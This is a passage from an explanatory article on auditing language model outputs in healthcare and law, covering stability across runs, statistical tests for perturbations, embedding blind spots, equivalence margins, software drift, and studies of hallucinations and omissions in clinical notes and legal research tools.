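| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 97.4% | 87.3% |

The smallest Llama model typically wrote the same note every time, and its notes were the least like the expert's. GPT-4o mini's notes were the most like the expert's, and typically no two were the same.

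All 12 models scored above 96% for similarity between runs, and Carandang and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the notes was stable. That is hard to judge from the score, because two notes on the same consultation share their headings and most of their medical terms, so they will score high even if they give different doses. In a 400-token note, if the match for one token falls from 1 to 0.6, the average falls only from 100% to 99.9%. To interpret a score of 96%, an auditor would need to know what two notes about different patients score, and what a note scores after someone adds a dangerous error to it. Similarity to the expert's note has the same weakness, so it can't replace checking a note's facts against the transcript.

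A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario and colleagues (2026) gave four small medical models 91 exam questions on children's hormone disorders, ten times each at a temperature of 0.3. In 65 cases a model chose the same option all ten times, and in 31 of those the option was wrong.

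### Outputs that other software cannot read

Some applications pass a model's output to other software that expects a fixed format, such as JSON. JSON labels each piece of text with a field name, and one missing bracket can make the whole output unreadable to the software. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, had three small models on a desktop computer edit 70 real admission notes from a hospital in Taiwan. The models had to return the edited note and three other fields as JSON without changing any clinical facts, and they processed each note three times.

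With JSON requested only in the prompt, Mistral 7B failed on 13 to 15 notes in each run, even after a second attempt. Ten notes failed in all three runs, and seven more failed in one or two. A single run would therefore have missed two to four of the 17 notes that failed at least once.

The position of the instructions also affected how many first attempts were unreadable. Llama 3 8B produced 12 unreadable first attempts in 700 when the instructions were in a separate system message, and 55 in 700 when the same instructions were at the start of the user's message.

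The researchers then switched on a setting that forces the output to fit the format, and all 630 outputs were readable, so a check of the format alone would have passed every one. But the typical edited note kept only 33% to 70% of the numbers in the original, depending on the model, and Llama 3 8B lost more of them with the setting on than off. Some of these numbers may not be missing, because the count includes "500 mg" but not "500mg", so a dose that lost only its space is counted as missing. Even so, a hospital should have someone read such notes before relying on them.

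### Comparing two sets of answers

Repeated runs show how much answers vary when nothing has changed. To find out whether a perturbation changes them further, Rauba and colleagues developed distribution-based perturbation analysis. The auditor collects $k$ answers to the original input, $y_1, \dots, y_k$, and $k$ answers to the altered input, $y'_1, \dots, y'_k$. An embedding model turns every answer into numbers, and the cosine similarity $s$ measures how alike two answers are. The auditor then forms two collections of similarities:

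$$P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j) : i < j\} \qquad P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j)\}$$

$P_0$ compares the original answers with each other, so it measures how much they vary without the perturbation. $P_1$ compares the original answers with the new ones. If the perturbation has no effect, the two collections should look about the same.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are. The auditor sorts the similarities into ranges, works out what share of each collection falls into each range $r$, and averages the two sets of shares to get $M$. Then

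$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12 \sum_r P_0(r)\log_2\frac{P_0(r)}{M(r)} + \tfrac12 \sum_r P_1(r)\log_2\frac{P_1(r)}{M(r)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the shares are the same and 1 if the collections have no range in common. The ranges are necessary because similarities can take any value. Without them, hardly any two values would coincide, and the divergence would be close to 1 for almost any data.

Suppose a patient sends a message asking about a swollen calf, and an auditor collects four answers to the original message and four to a version with spelling mistakes. All four answers to the original advise seeing a doctor today. Of the answers to the misspelled version, one gives the same advice and three advise waiting a week. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that any two answers have a similarity of 0.95 if they give the same advice and 0.80 if they give different advice.

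The four original answers form six pairs, all with a similarity of 0.95. There are 16 pairs of an original and a new answer, four at 0.95 and twelve at 0.80. So the shares are 1 and 0 in $P_0$, ¼ and ¾ in $P_1$, and ⅝ and ⅜ in $M$, which gives

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12 \log_2\frac{1}{0.625} + \tfrac12\left(0.25\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.625} + 0.75\log_2\frac{0.75}{0.375}\right) \approx 0.55$$

To see whether chance could produce a divergence of 0.55, the auditor shuffles the eight answers, as in the earlier example with risk scores, and splits them again into an "original" and a "new" group of four. There are 70 ways to do this:

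| Answers advising a wait in the "original" group | Number of ways | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.05 |

Five of the 70 splits give a divergence at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 5/70, or 0.07. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, even though three of the four answers changed. With eight answers to each version in the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.003. Larger samples have too many splits to list, so the auditor draws splits at random.

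The auditor has to shuffle whole answers rather than individual similarities. The 22 similarities in this example come from only eight answers, so one unusual answer affects several of them. Treating them as 22 independent observations would make the p-value too small.

### Doctors, comedians and cholesterol

In their first case study, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a health question. Four of the roles were medical and should have made little difference, while the other four, which included a comedian and a child, should have changed the answers. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the medical roles significantly changed the answers, while the other roles did in five of eight tests. For seven smaller models, the medical roles significantly changed the answers in 7 of 28 tests and the other roles in 6 of 28.

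The researchers take this as evidence that smaller models are less robust. That is true of some, such as Gemma 2 9B, whose answers changed only for three medical roles. But Llama 3.1 8B's answers changed for three non-medical roles and no medical ones, a cleaner result than GPT-4's, whose answers changed for two non-medical roles and no medical ones. Phi-3-mini's answers did not change significantly for any role. They may have been stable, or the samples may have been too small to show a change.

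The second case study combines invariance and directional tests. The researchers asked models for advice on preventing heart disease in invented patients, according to British guidelines. Control changes, such as a different name, should not affect the advice, while target changes, such as a cholesterol value that puts the patient in another risk group, should. The false positive rate is the share of control changes with a significant p-value, and the true positive rate is the same share for target changes. An auditor would choose Phi-3 if they accept false positives for 1% of control changes, and Mistral 7B if they accept 5%. The test detects only whether the advice changed, so it would count a model as successful even if it responded to higher cholesterol by stopping the patient's statin.

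The third study kept the prompt the same and changed the model. Only SmolLM's and Llama 3.1's answers differed significantly from GPT-4's. A hospital that wants to move to a cheaper model could use the same comparison to rule out candidates, but not to approve one, since the test can miss a real difference when there are too few answers.

### Results that depend on how similarity is measured

None of the four medical roles significantly changed GPT-3.5's answers when the change was measured with OpenAI's embedding model, but all four did when it was measured with each of three other embedding models. Effect sizes were more consistent. On those three models, they were between 0.02 and 0.09 for the medical roles and between 0.35 and 0.48 for the child role, so an auditor who looked at effect sizes would have reached much the same conclusion each time.

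Rauba and colleagues also tried other ways of measuring the distance between sets of answers. Two of the eight roles were significant under the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but all eight were significant under each of three versions of energy distance. These results contradict their description of the significance decisions as consistent.

Long inputs make the test less sensitive. When the researchers lengthened the prompt to 800 tokens or more, no role had a significant effect, not even the comedian. Many patient records are longer than that, so an application tested on them could pass even if its answers had changed in meaning.

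The formula itself can also miss changes in the advice given to borderline patients. Suppose five of ten original answers advise seeing a doctor today and five advise waiting, while all ten new answers advise waiting. The original answers agree with each other in 20 of 45 pairs (44%) and with the new answers in 50 of 100 (50%). These two collections look almost the same, and the p-value is 0.65. Comparing how many answers advise a visit today, five of ten against none of ten, gives a p-value of 0.03. The method misses the change because it never compares the new answers with each other. Adding those comparisons as a third collection would fix this, since the new answers here agree in every pair.

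### A tenfold dose can look like the same answer

"Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day" differ by one character. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether embedding models capture such differences. It used 1,000 questions, such as who owns more than 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. Across 13 models, the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

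Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found that similarity depends heavily on the characters in a phrase. Two popular embedding models rated 2.5 kilograms as closer to 7.5 kilograms than to 3 kilograms, presumably because of the shared ".5". Across 24 models, similarity ranked pairs of quantities correctly 68% of the time, where guessing would again score 50%. Neither study tested drug doses, but the models are unlikely to be more accurate on them.

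Similarity scores can also stay high when a small word reverses the meaning. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports similarities of 0.80 to 0.96 between "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour". Harmless rewording can score much lower. In *Interpretable multimodal reasoning for robo-advisory*, a sentence about attending a meeting at the office scored 0.47 against a paraphrase and 0.63 against a sentence about having breakfast at the office. With scores like these, no cutoff separates harmless changes from dangerous ones.

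A language model acting as judge can also underestimate a change in meaning. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 overestimated the similarity of paired radiology reports that differed by a single negation.

A permutation test can't recover information that the embedding has lost. If every new answer multiplied the dose by ten, $P_0$ and $P_1$ might still nearly coincide. The test can also detect differences that don't affect the medical content, since the comedian's answers may have differed only in their jokes. An auditor who already knows which facts matter should extract them from each answer (drug, dose, unit, frequency, urgency) and compare them exactly. Similarity scores are then useful for finding changes that nobody thought to look for. Before relying on them, the auditor can multiply the dose by ten in copies of a few answers and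 check whether the scores change.

### Showing that a change is harmless

In the swollen-calf example, most of the advice changed, but the p-value was 0.07. Rauba and colleagues note that a nonsignificant result means only that the test detected no shift with the chosen similarity measure.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the true change is at least as large as the equivalence margin, $\varepsilon$. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one for whether the change is below $+\varepsilon$ and one for whether it is above $-\varepsilon$. If both are significant at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the change is smaller than the margin. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$.

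*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used this method to test whether one model could replace another. The task was to turn 635 rules into workflows, and the margin was five percentage points. A set-up built on GPT-5.3-chat was equivalent to GPT-5.2, but the best set-up with GPT-4.1 would have needed a margin of 12 points to count as equivalent. Each set-up ran only once, so the results don't account for variation between runs. A difference can also be statistically significant but smaller than the margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and the margin was 10.

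A flip rate can't fall below zero, so the auditor needs only its upper confidence bound. Suppose a vendor changes the prompt, and the decision flips for 3 of 300 patients. The observed rate is 1%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.6%, so the application does not meet a margin of 2%.

With 300 patients, an application could have at most one flip and still pass. If its true flip rate were 1%, it would have about a 20% chance of passing, so the test would usually fail an application that should pass. With 600 patients, it could pass with six flips, which would put the upper bound just under 2%. With 1,000 patients, an application with a true flip rate of 1% would pass about 79% of the time. These figures assume that every case is a different patient, not one of several versions of the same patient.

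If repeated runs of the old prompt already give different decisions for 5% of patients, no new prompt can keep changed decisions below 2% when each prompt is run only once. The auditor can instead compare each prompt's majority decision over several runs, or test whether decisions differ between the old and new prompts at a rate at most two percentage points higher than between runs of the old prompt.

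### Where the margin comes from

Researchers have justified their margins in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used three points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used five points because the best group of models led the next by 30 to 48 points, and also gave results for margins of three and seven. *PRISM* (2026) adopted a margin of seven points at a reviewer's suggestion, after the researchers had seen the main results. It therefore labels the analysis exploratory, since it is easy to find a margin that fits results already known.

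Another option is to report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the 300 patients above, that would be 2.6%. Readers can then apply their own standard, but a hospital still has to decide the largest margin it will accept, and it should do so before it sees the result.

None of these justifications would suit a hospital, because disagreement among raters does not show how many patients a change could harm. A margin of 2% may be reasonable for switches between "same day" and "routine", but a hospital might want 0.1% for switches that send an emergency home. Showing that would take about 3,000 emergencies without a single such switch. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also a poor basis for a margin, because nobody knows how many patients a divergence of 0.1 would harm.

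### The same model on a different machine

A change to the system, like a change to the input, may alter the meaning of a written answer. D'Amario and colleagues ran their four best models on two computers at temperature 0, with the same prompt, model files and main software library. One computer used version 11.8 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards, and the other used version 12.8.

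| Model | Difference in accuracy | Same answer on both computers |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 4.4 points | 60% |
| Diabetica-o1 | 2.2 points | 63% |
| Diabetica-7B | 1.1 points | 75% |
| Meditron3-8B | 1.1 points | 45% |

An auditor who compared only accuracy would have found no significant difference, although between a quarter and more than half of the answers had changed. An equivalence test on accuracy could miss the same changes, so the equivalence margin should apply to the flip rate instead.

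The researchers attribute the changes to CUDA, but the computers also had different graphics cards, an L40S and an RTX 5090, so the comparison can't separate the effect of CUDA from that of the cards. The models also answered only 30% to 35% of the questions correctly on the first computer, when guessing among five options would give 20%. A more accurate model would probably have fewer near-ties between options, so rounding differences would change fewer of its answers.

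Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) isolated the effect of software better in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. They ran five models on one type of graphics card at temperature 0 and changed only the inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates its text. For a small DeepSeek model, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 78.5% with the reference software and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama, and the two gave different answers to 27% of the questions. That was the extreme case, and the median gap between the best and worst engine was about three percentage points over all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

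The researchers traced the differences to rounding and to default settings that vary between engines. The settings are easier to fix, because a hospital that runs its own model can record and copy them. A hospital that uses a vendor's model usually can't see which engine runs the model.

### Watching for changes nobody announces

A vendor may change a model, an engine or a hidden prompt without telling its customers. Laboratories guard against similar problems by regularly measuring control samples with known values. In *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models*, Harada (2026) proposes checking language models the same way, with a fixed panel of questions.

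The questions are unusual. ChatGPT 5.4 had to imagine two things as solid blocks of the same size and choose the harder one. Ten were materials, from marshmallow to steel, and five were concepts that come up in sensitive conversations: life, kindness, silence, justice and death. From 190 choices, Harada estimated a hardness $\theta$ for every item with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that item $i$ wins against item $j$ is

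$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

On a scale with marshmallow at 0 and steel at 100, death scored 87, justice 76 and life 6. ChatGPT chose the same winner every time in all 64 pairs that appeared more than once. Changing the tone or language of the prompt reversed no choices, while a broader change reversed 3 of 36. A model run locally repeated its choice in only 58 of 64 pairs and ranked polycarbonate above steel.

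So the panel can produce a repeatable baseline within one session. Harada acknowledges that the panel has not yet detected drift, since the study did not repeat it after a known update, and that hardness ratings have no established connection to safety. The panel could miss a model that started telling patients with chest pain to wait if the model's hardness ratings, such as death being harder than glass, stayed the same.

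The scores also depend on how the panel is set up. Silence scored 50 in an earlier pilot but 21 in the main run, with a confidence interval of 12 to 24. Life ranked above kindness in the pilot and below it in the main run. The model may not have changed between the two, but a hospital that saw such a jump would still have to investigate it.

A panel of the hospital's own cases would be more useful. It could contain a few hundred patient messages, including borderline ones, with agreed answers, so that the hospital could score the decisions directly. The hospital would also need to limit false alarms. If nothing changes, monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests reduces that to about 5%.

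### When to audit again

Harada recommends rerunning the panel after a vendor update, a change to the prompt or a safety incident, and at regular intervals in between. The size of the new audit should depend on what changed:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New wording or message format in the prompt | All stored cases, comparing decisions and unreadable outputs |
| New engine, hardware or provider | All stored cases, comparing decisions with the old ones |
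| New model version | The whole audit, including perturbations |
| New source or layout of patient data | Tests on real records in the new form |
| New language, patient group or task | A new audit with cases from that group or task |
| New clinical guideline | Scoring of stored outputs against the new reference standard |
| Serious error or panel alarm | The failed case, and new cases that resemble it |

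The table should include even small edits to the prompt. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tested prompts for extracting information from medical records and found that prompts with similar accuracy could have very different flip rates when reworded. So even if a vendor says a new prompt is just as accurate, it may be less stable.

The hospital can only make these comparisons if it has kept the old outputs. It should store several runs for each case, because one run can't show how often the old version gave conflicting answers to the same case. When a vendor announces that it will retire a model, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same cases while both are still available.

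## Checking generated text against its sources in medicine and law

A reviewer has to check a generated text against its source, such as a consultation, a patient's record or a court's decision. As with reworded messages, the reviewer has to look for both inventions, which researchers usually call hallucinations, and omissions.

### How doctors labelled the notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments on notes from mock GP consultations. GPT-4 generated almost all the notes, and most experiments tested a different prompt or workflow. Each experiment used 25 transcripts, for a total of 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences.

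Fifty doctors did the labelling for £5 a note, with two doctors on each note. They checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of the note. They also went through the transcript and marked every clinically relevant sentence that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The researchers divided the inventions into four types:

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
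| Fabrication | 82 | The plan includes an urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody mentioned |
| Negation | 56 | The patient reported tiredness and feeling hot, but the note records no other significant symptoms |
| Mixed-up context | 33 | Mould and dust in the patient's home become hazards at work |
| Assumed cause | 20 | The note calls chest pain possibly stress-related, though the doctor never linked it to stress |

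The doctors found 191 inventions, or 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and 1,712 omissions, or 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. The omission rate among clinically relevant sentences must be higher, because the transcripts are full of greetings and small talk that don't belong in a note.

All seven authors worked for Tortus AI, including its chief executive, and the first two prompts came from the company's product. Volunteer doctors from outside the study team did the first round of labelling, but the company's senior clinicians settled the disagreements, and two of the authors scored how much harm the errors could do.

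### Grading the severity of errors

The doctors called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. For example, leaving out that a patient with chest pain smoked two packs a day was a major error, but leaving out that a patient with asthma didn't smoke was a minor one.

By this definition, 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that inventions are more likely to cause harm. This is true per error, but omissions were so common that there were 286 major omissions and 84 major inventions. Eliminating every invention would therefore leave 77% of the major errors.

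The researchers then graded each major error by combining its likelihood with its worst plausible consequence, using a scheme based on the certification of medical devices. The consequences range from a minor injury to one patient to the deaths of several. The lowest likelihood category covers errors that occur less than 1% of the time, and 25 notes are too few to show that an error is that rare. Even if none of the 25 contains a given error, up to 11% of all notes could still contain it.

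Larger samples can also miss rare errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians reviewed 356 of 7,545 notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do. If one note in 1,000 contained a dangerous error, a random sample of 356 would have a 70% chance of containing no such errors.

### From sentences to notes

A doctor signs a whole note, so a hospital needs to know how many notes contain an error. The average note in the study had about 29 sentences. If every sentence has the same probability $p$ of containing an invention, and the sentences are independent, the share of notes with at least one invention is

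$$1 - (1-p)^n = 1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{29} \approx 0.35$$

The same calculation works for omissions, using the average of 110 sentences per transcript.

| Error | Rate per sentence | Average per note | Notes with at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any invention | 1.47% | 0.42 | 35% |
| Major invention | 0.65% | 0.19 | 17% |
| Any omission | 3.45% | 3.8 | 98% |
| Major omission | 0.58% | 0.64 | 47% |

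Errors are independent if an error in one sentence doesn't make an error in the next more likely. That is doubtful here, because a model that confuses the patient's diabetes with her mother's may repeat the mistake in the history, the assessment and the plan. The 191 inventions would affect 42% of notes if each were in a different note, but only 14% (64 notes) if they came in threes. The averages per note are correct either way, and the researchers could count the affected notes directly from their labels.

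Inventions clustered by prompt, since a single experiment produced 54 of the 191. The overall rate of 1.47% therefore includes results from prompts that the researchers rejected. A hospital would use one prompt, so it needs the rate for that prompt.

### What the prompt changes did

These are the errors in five of the experiments, each with 25 notes:

| Experiment | Major inventions | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
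|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 5. Model lists the facts first | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 8. Revised template and style | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 6. JSON output | 4 or fewer | 61 | 130 |
| 11. JSON output, revised | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The prompt in experiment 3 warned the model that every decision was "life or death". The prompt in experiment 8 dropped the warning and gave more specific instructions: include important negative findings such as "no fever", keep quantities, always record whether the patient has drug allergies, and write "unknown" where a problem's status is missing. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10. If the prompts were equally good and errors were independent, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

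Asgari and colleagues also report a 75% reduction in major inventions, but only from four to one. If the two prompts were equally good, five errors would still split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time. The researchers aimed to change one thing at a time, but they changed several in experiment 8, so nobody can tell which instruction helped.

In Experiment 5, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Major inventions rose to 25, perhaps because a list loses the context that shows how the facts fit together, and the researchers dropped the method.

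The revised JSON prompt eliminated major omissions, at least in these 25 notes. But the researchers refined the prompts and counted errors on the same set of consultations, then singled out experiments 8 and 11 because they had the fewest errors. Those low error counts are probably partly luck, so the final prompt needs to be tested on consultations that weren't used to develop it. Experiment 18 used notes from another dataset, but the article doesn't report its results separately.

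According to the abstract, the refined prompts brought major errors below the rates reported for human note-takers. The human figure, one error and four omissions per note, comes from an earlier study and apparently includes minor errors. When minor omissions are counted, the notes from experiment 8 had 3.4 omissions each, only slightly fewer than four. In the researchers' own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more major fabrications than those from experiment 8, but fewer omissions.

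### Twelve percent of what?

Hospital records are much longer than consultations, so a tool that summarises them must also select which parts to process. In a preprint from August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated such a tool, Epic IP Insights, in a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results.

The 12% in that headline is a share of claims, not of patients or summaries. The researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 single checkable claims, called "atomic content units", and an automated detector flagged 11.79% of them as invented. That is about 7 of the 60 claims in an average summary. If the errors were independent, practically every summary would contain at least one.

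The measured rate of inventions depends on the detector's accuracy. Physicians checked the detector on five summaries with 295 claims and agreed with it on all but nine. If the same pattern held elsewhere, the true rate could range from about 9%, if all the disagreements were false alarms, to about 15%, if all were missed inventions. The 97% agreement rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that never flagged anything would agree with the physicians 88% of the time if 12% of claims were inventions. Five summaries are too few to establish how accurate the detector is.

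The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. This figure alone doesn't show how much useful information was lost, since hospital notes often repeat each other. But if an allergy appears only in a note that the tool never read, the summary can't include it, and a reviewer who compares the summary only with the notes the tool read won't notice the omission.

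*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego whose design limited what the model received. The tool read only three kinds of note, and the notes and summary together had to fit into 8,192 tokens. Instructing the model to include everything important can't make it include information missing from its input.

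Of the clinicians surveyed about IP Insights, 97.8% found it easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. A clinician who approved one summary would still have to check a regenerated version, because only 37.9% of regenerated pairs had the same meaning.

The rate of inventions in the hospital summaries is eight times the rate in Tortus AI's notes. The hospital rate counts claims and the Tortus rate counts sentences, but that can't explain the gap. A sentence often contains several claims and counts as wrong if any of them is, so converting the hospital rate to sentences would normally widen the gap. Possible reasons for it are the longer source, the different tool, the definition of an invention and the automated detector. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Ranking products by such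 figures makes little sense unless the studies used the same kind of source, the same definition and comparable reviewers.

### Correct answers and supported answers in law

In the study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors sometimes labelled a medically accurate sentence as an invention because nobody in the consultation had said it. Lawyers also need to distinguish between whether a statement is accurate and whether its source supports it, because a correct statement of the law is of little use in court if the case cited for it is about something else.

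Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) built their audit in *Hallucination-Free?* around this distinction. They tested three commercial legal research tools in spring 2024. Each tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a legal database and passes the results to a language model. One vendor had advertised "hallucination-free" citations.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and preregistered them, putting the list on record before the test so that they could not select questions that the tools had failed. Eighty questions were about general law, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. Reviewers then judged whether each answer was correct and whether its citations supported it. The table applies their labels to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to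 same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| No | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Incomplete |

A link to a real case is not enough to show that an answer is correct. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool offered a real case that another judge had decided. Such errors can be harder to catch than an invented case, because a lawyer has to read the decision to notice them.

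| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more often than any of the legal research tools. Nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's answers are wrong or wrongly supported when incomplete answers are excluded, although it seems as safe as Lexis+ AI when they are included.

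Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If errors were independent and equally likely at every word, Lexis+ AI's rate would rise from 21% to about 31% if its answers averaged 350 words. Length may therefore explain a little under half of the gap.

The tools also hallucinated for different reasons. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often after the tool had found relevant documents. Poor retrieval was the most common cause for Lexis+ AI, at 47%, so Lexis+ AI would probably have benefited more than Westlaw from a better search engine.

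### The dispute over access

Thomson Reuters owns both Westlaw and Practical Law. It refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the researchers first tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on guides, checklists and similar material. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports criticism that they tested the wrong product. Thomson Reuters made the same objection in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, saying that Practical Law was not intended for researching primary law.

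The objection was reasonable, though Thomson Reuters had caused the problem by refusing access. The company then granted it, and the researchers ran their questions on the Westlaw tool in May 2024. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported a worse result for the company, with a hallucination rate twice that of LexisNexis.

Thomson Reuters put the tool's accuracy at about 90%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024). In its published reply, the company said it had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading the answers. Both 90% and 42% could be right if the tests differed in difficulty. For example, a tool that correctly answers 95% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones would score 90% on a test with 9% hard questions and 42% on a test with 96% hard questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately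 chose challenging questions and state that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. Hard questions were fair for their purpose, which was to find out whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations.

Only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask, but outsiders can't check a score of 90% without seeing the questions and the grading rules. Magesh and colleagues released half of their dataset and kept a random half back so a later test could use questions that no model had seen in training.

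The scores are now out of date, because LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test and far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) also covers later research, but notes that even a 2025 study tested models from 2024. It warns that exact percentages go out of date within months, so it concentrates on patterns that recur across studies, such as the effect of the underlying model and the data it can access. A law firm choosing a tool today would have to test it with its own questions, but could reuse the test's labels.

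### How far reviewers agree

To test their labels, Magesh and colleagues had a fourth reviewer grade 48 of the answers using only the written instructions. The new grades matched the old ones in 41 cases, or 85%. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here it was 0.77, which suggests that the instructions were clear enough for another lawyer to apply.

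Correcting for chance matters even more when errors are rare. Suppose two doctors each flag 15 of 1,000 sentences as inventions, with only five in common. They agree on 980 sentences, or 98%. Because they flag so few, they would agree on 97% by chance, so kappa is only 0.32. Asgari and colleagues do not report how often their two reviewers agreed.

With two reviewers, an auditor can also estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one doctor finds 30 invented statements in a set of notes and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The second doctor found 18 of the first doctor's 30, or 60%. If the second doctor found 60% of all the invented statements, there are 24/0.6 = 40 in total. Together the doctors found 36, so they missed about four. This assumes that they miss errors independently. Both tend to miss subtle errors, so the true number missed is probably higher.

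Many medical evaluations are less thorough than this. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged models' answers about health. Panels usually had five members or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty. Many studies used five-point scales or scoring rules the researchers had written themselves. A hospital can't convert an average accuracy rating of 4.2 out of 5 into the number of dangerous errors per note.

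Standard evaluation forms would make studies easier to compare. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), by a team that included Epic, offers one for clinical summaries. It also helps to hide from reviewers whether a doctor or a model wrote the text, as *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) did. In that study, 22 physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays, with two reviewers judging each summary.

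Measuring how much doctors edit the drafts can't replace the review, even though software can do it automatically, because few edits may only mean that the doctor trusted the draft. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot with 100 hospital admissions in which residents edited AI-written summaries less than physician-written ones, but senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones.

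### Language models as judges

Checking every sentence by hand is slow and expensive, so Asgari and colleagues suggest that language models could do most of the checking while clinicians inspect a sample. Magesh and colleagues decided against using models as checkers in their audit, arguing that models couldn't reliably tell a court's ruling from its passing remarks. They also argued that evidence of an error often lay outside the cited document, for example in a later case that overruled it.

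The argument about ability dates from 2024 and may no longer hold for the best models. The argument about missing evidence still applies to any judge, human or machine, that sees only the cited page. Letting the judge search the whole legal database, or the patient's entire record in medicine, would address this problem.

A judge that works well on news articles may fail on medical text. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) says it is uncertain whether general-purpose detectors work on summaries of conversations between patients and clinicians. Testing them is difficult because invented details are rare, so a random sample contains few examples. Planting known errors in copies of some notes shows how many the judge catches. The same method can test similarity scores and human reviewers.

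Clinicians also need to check some of the claims that the judge accepts. Suppose a judge examines 10,000 claims and flags 1,200. Clinicians check 200 of the flagged claims and confirm 150 as inventions, or 75%. They also check 400 of the claims that the judge accepted and find eight inventions, or 2%. The estimated total is

$$1{,}200 \times 0.75 + 8{,}800 \times 0.02 = 900 + 176 = 1{,}076$$

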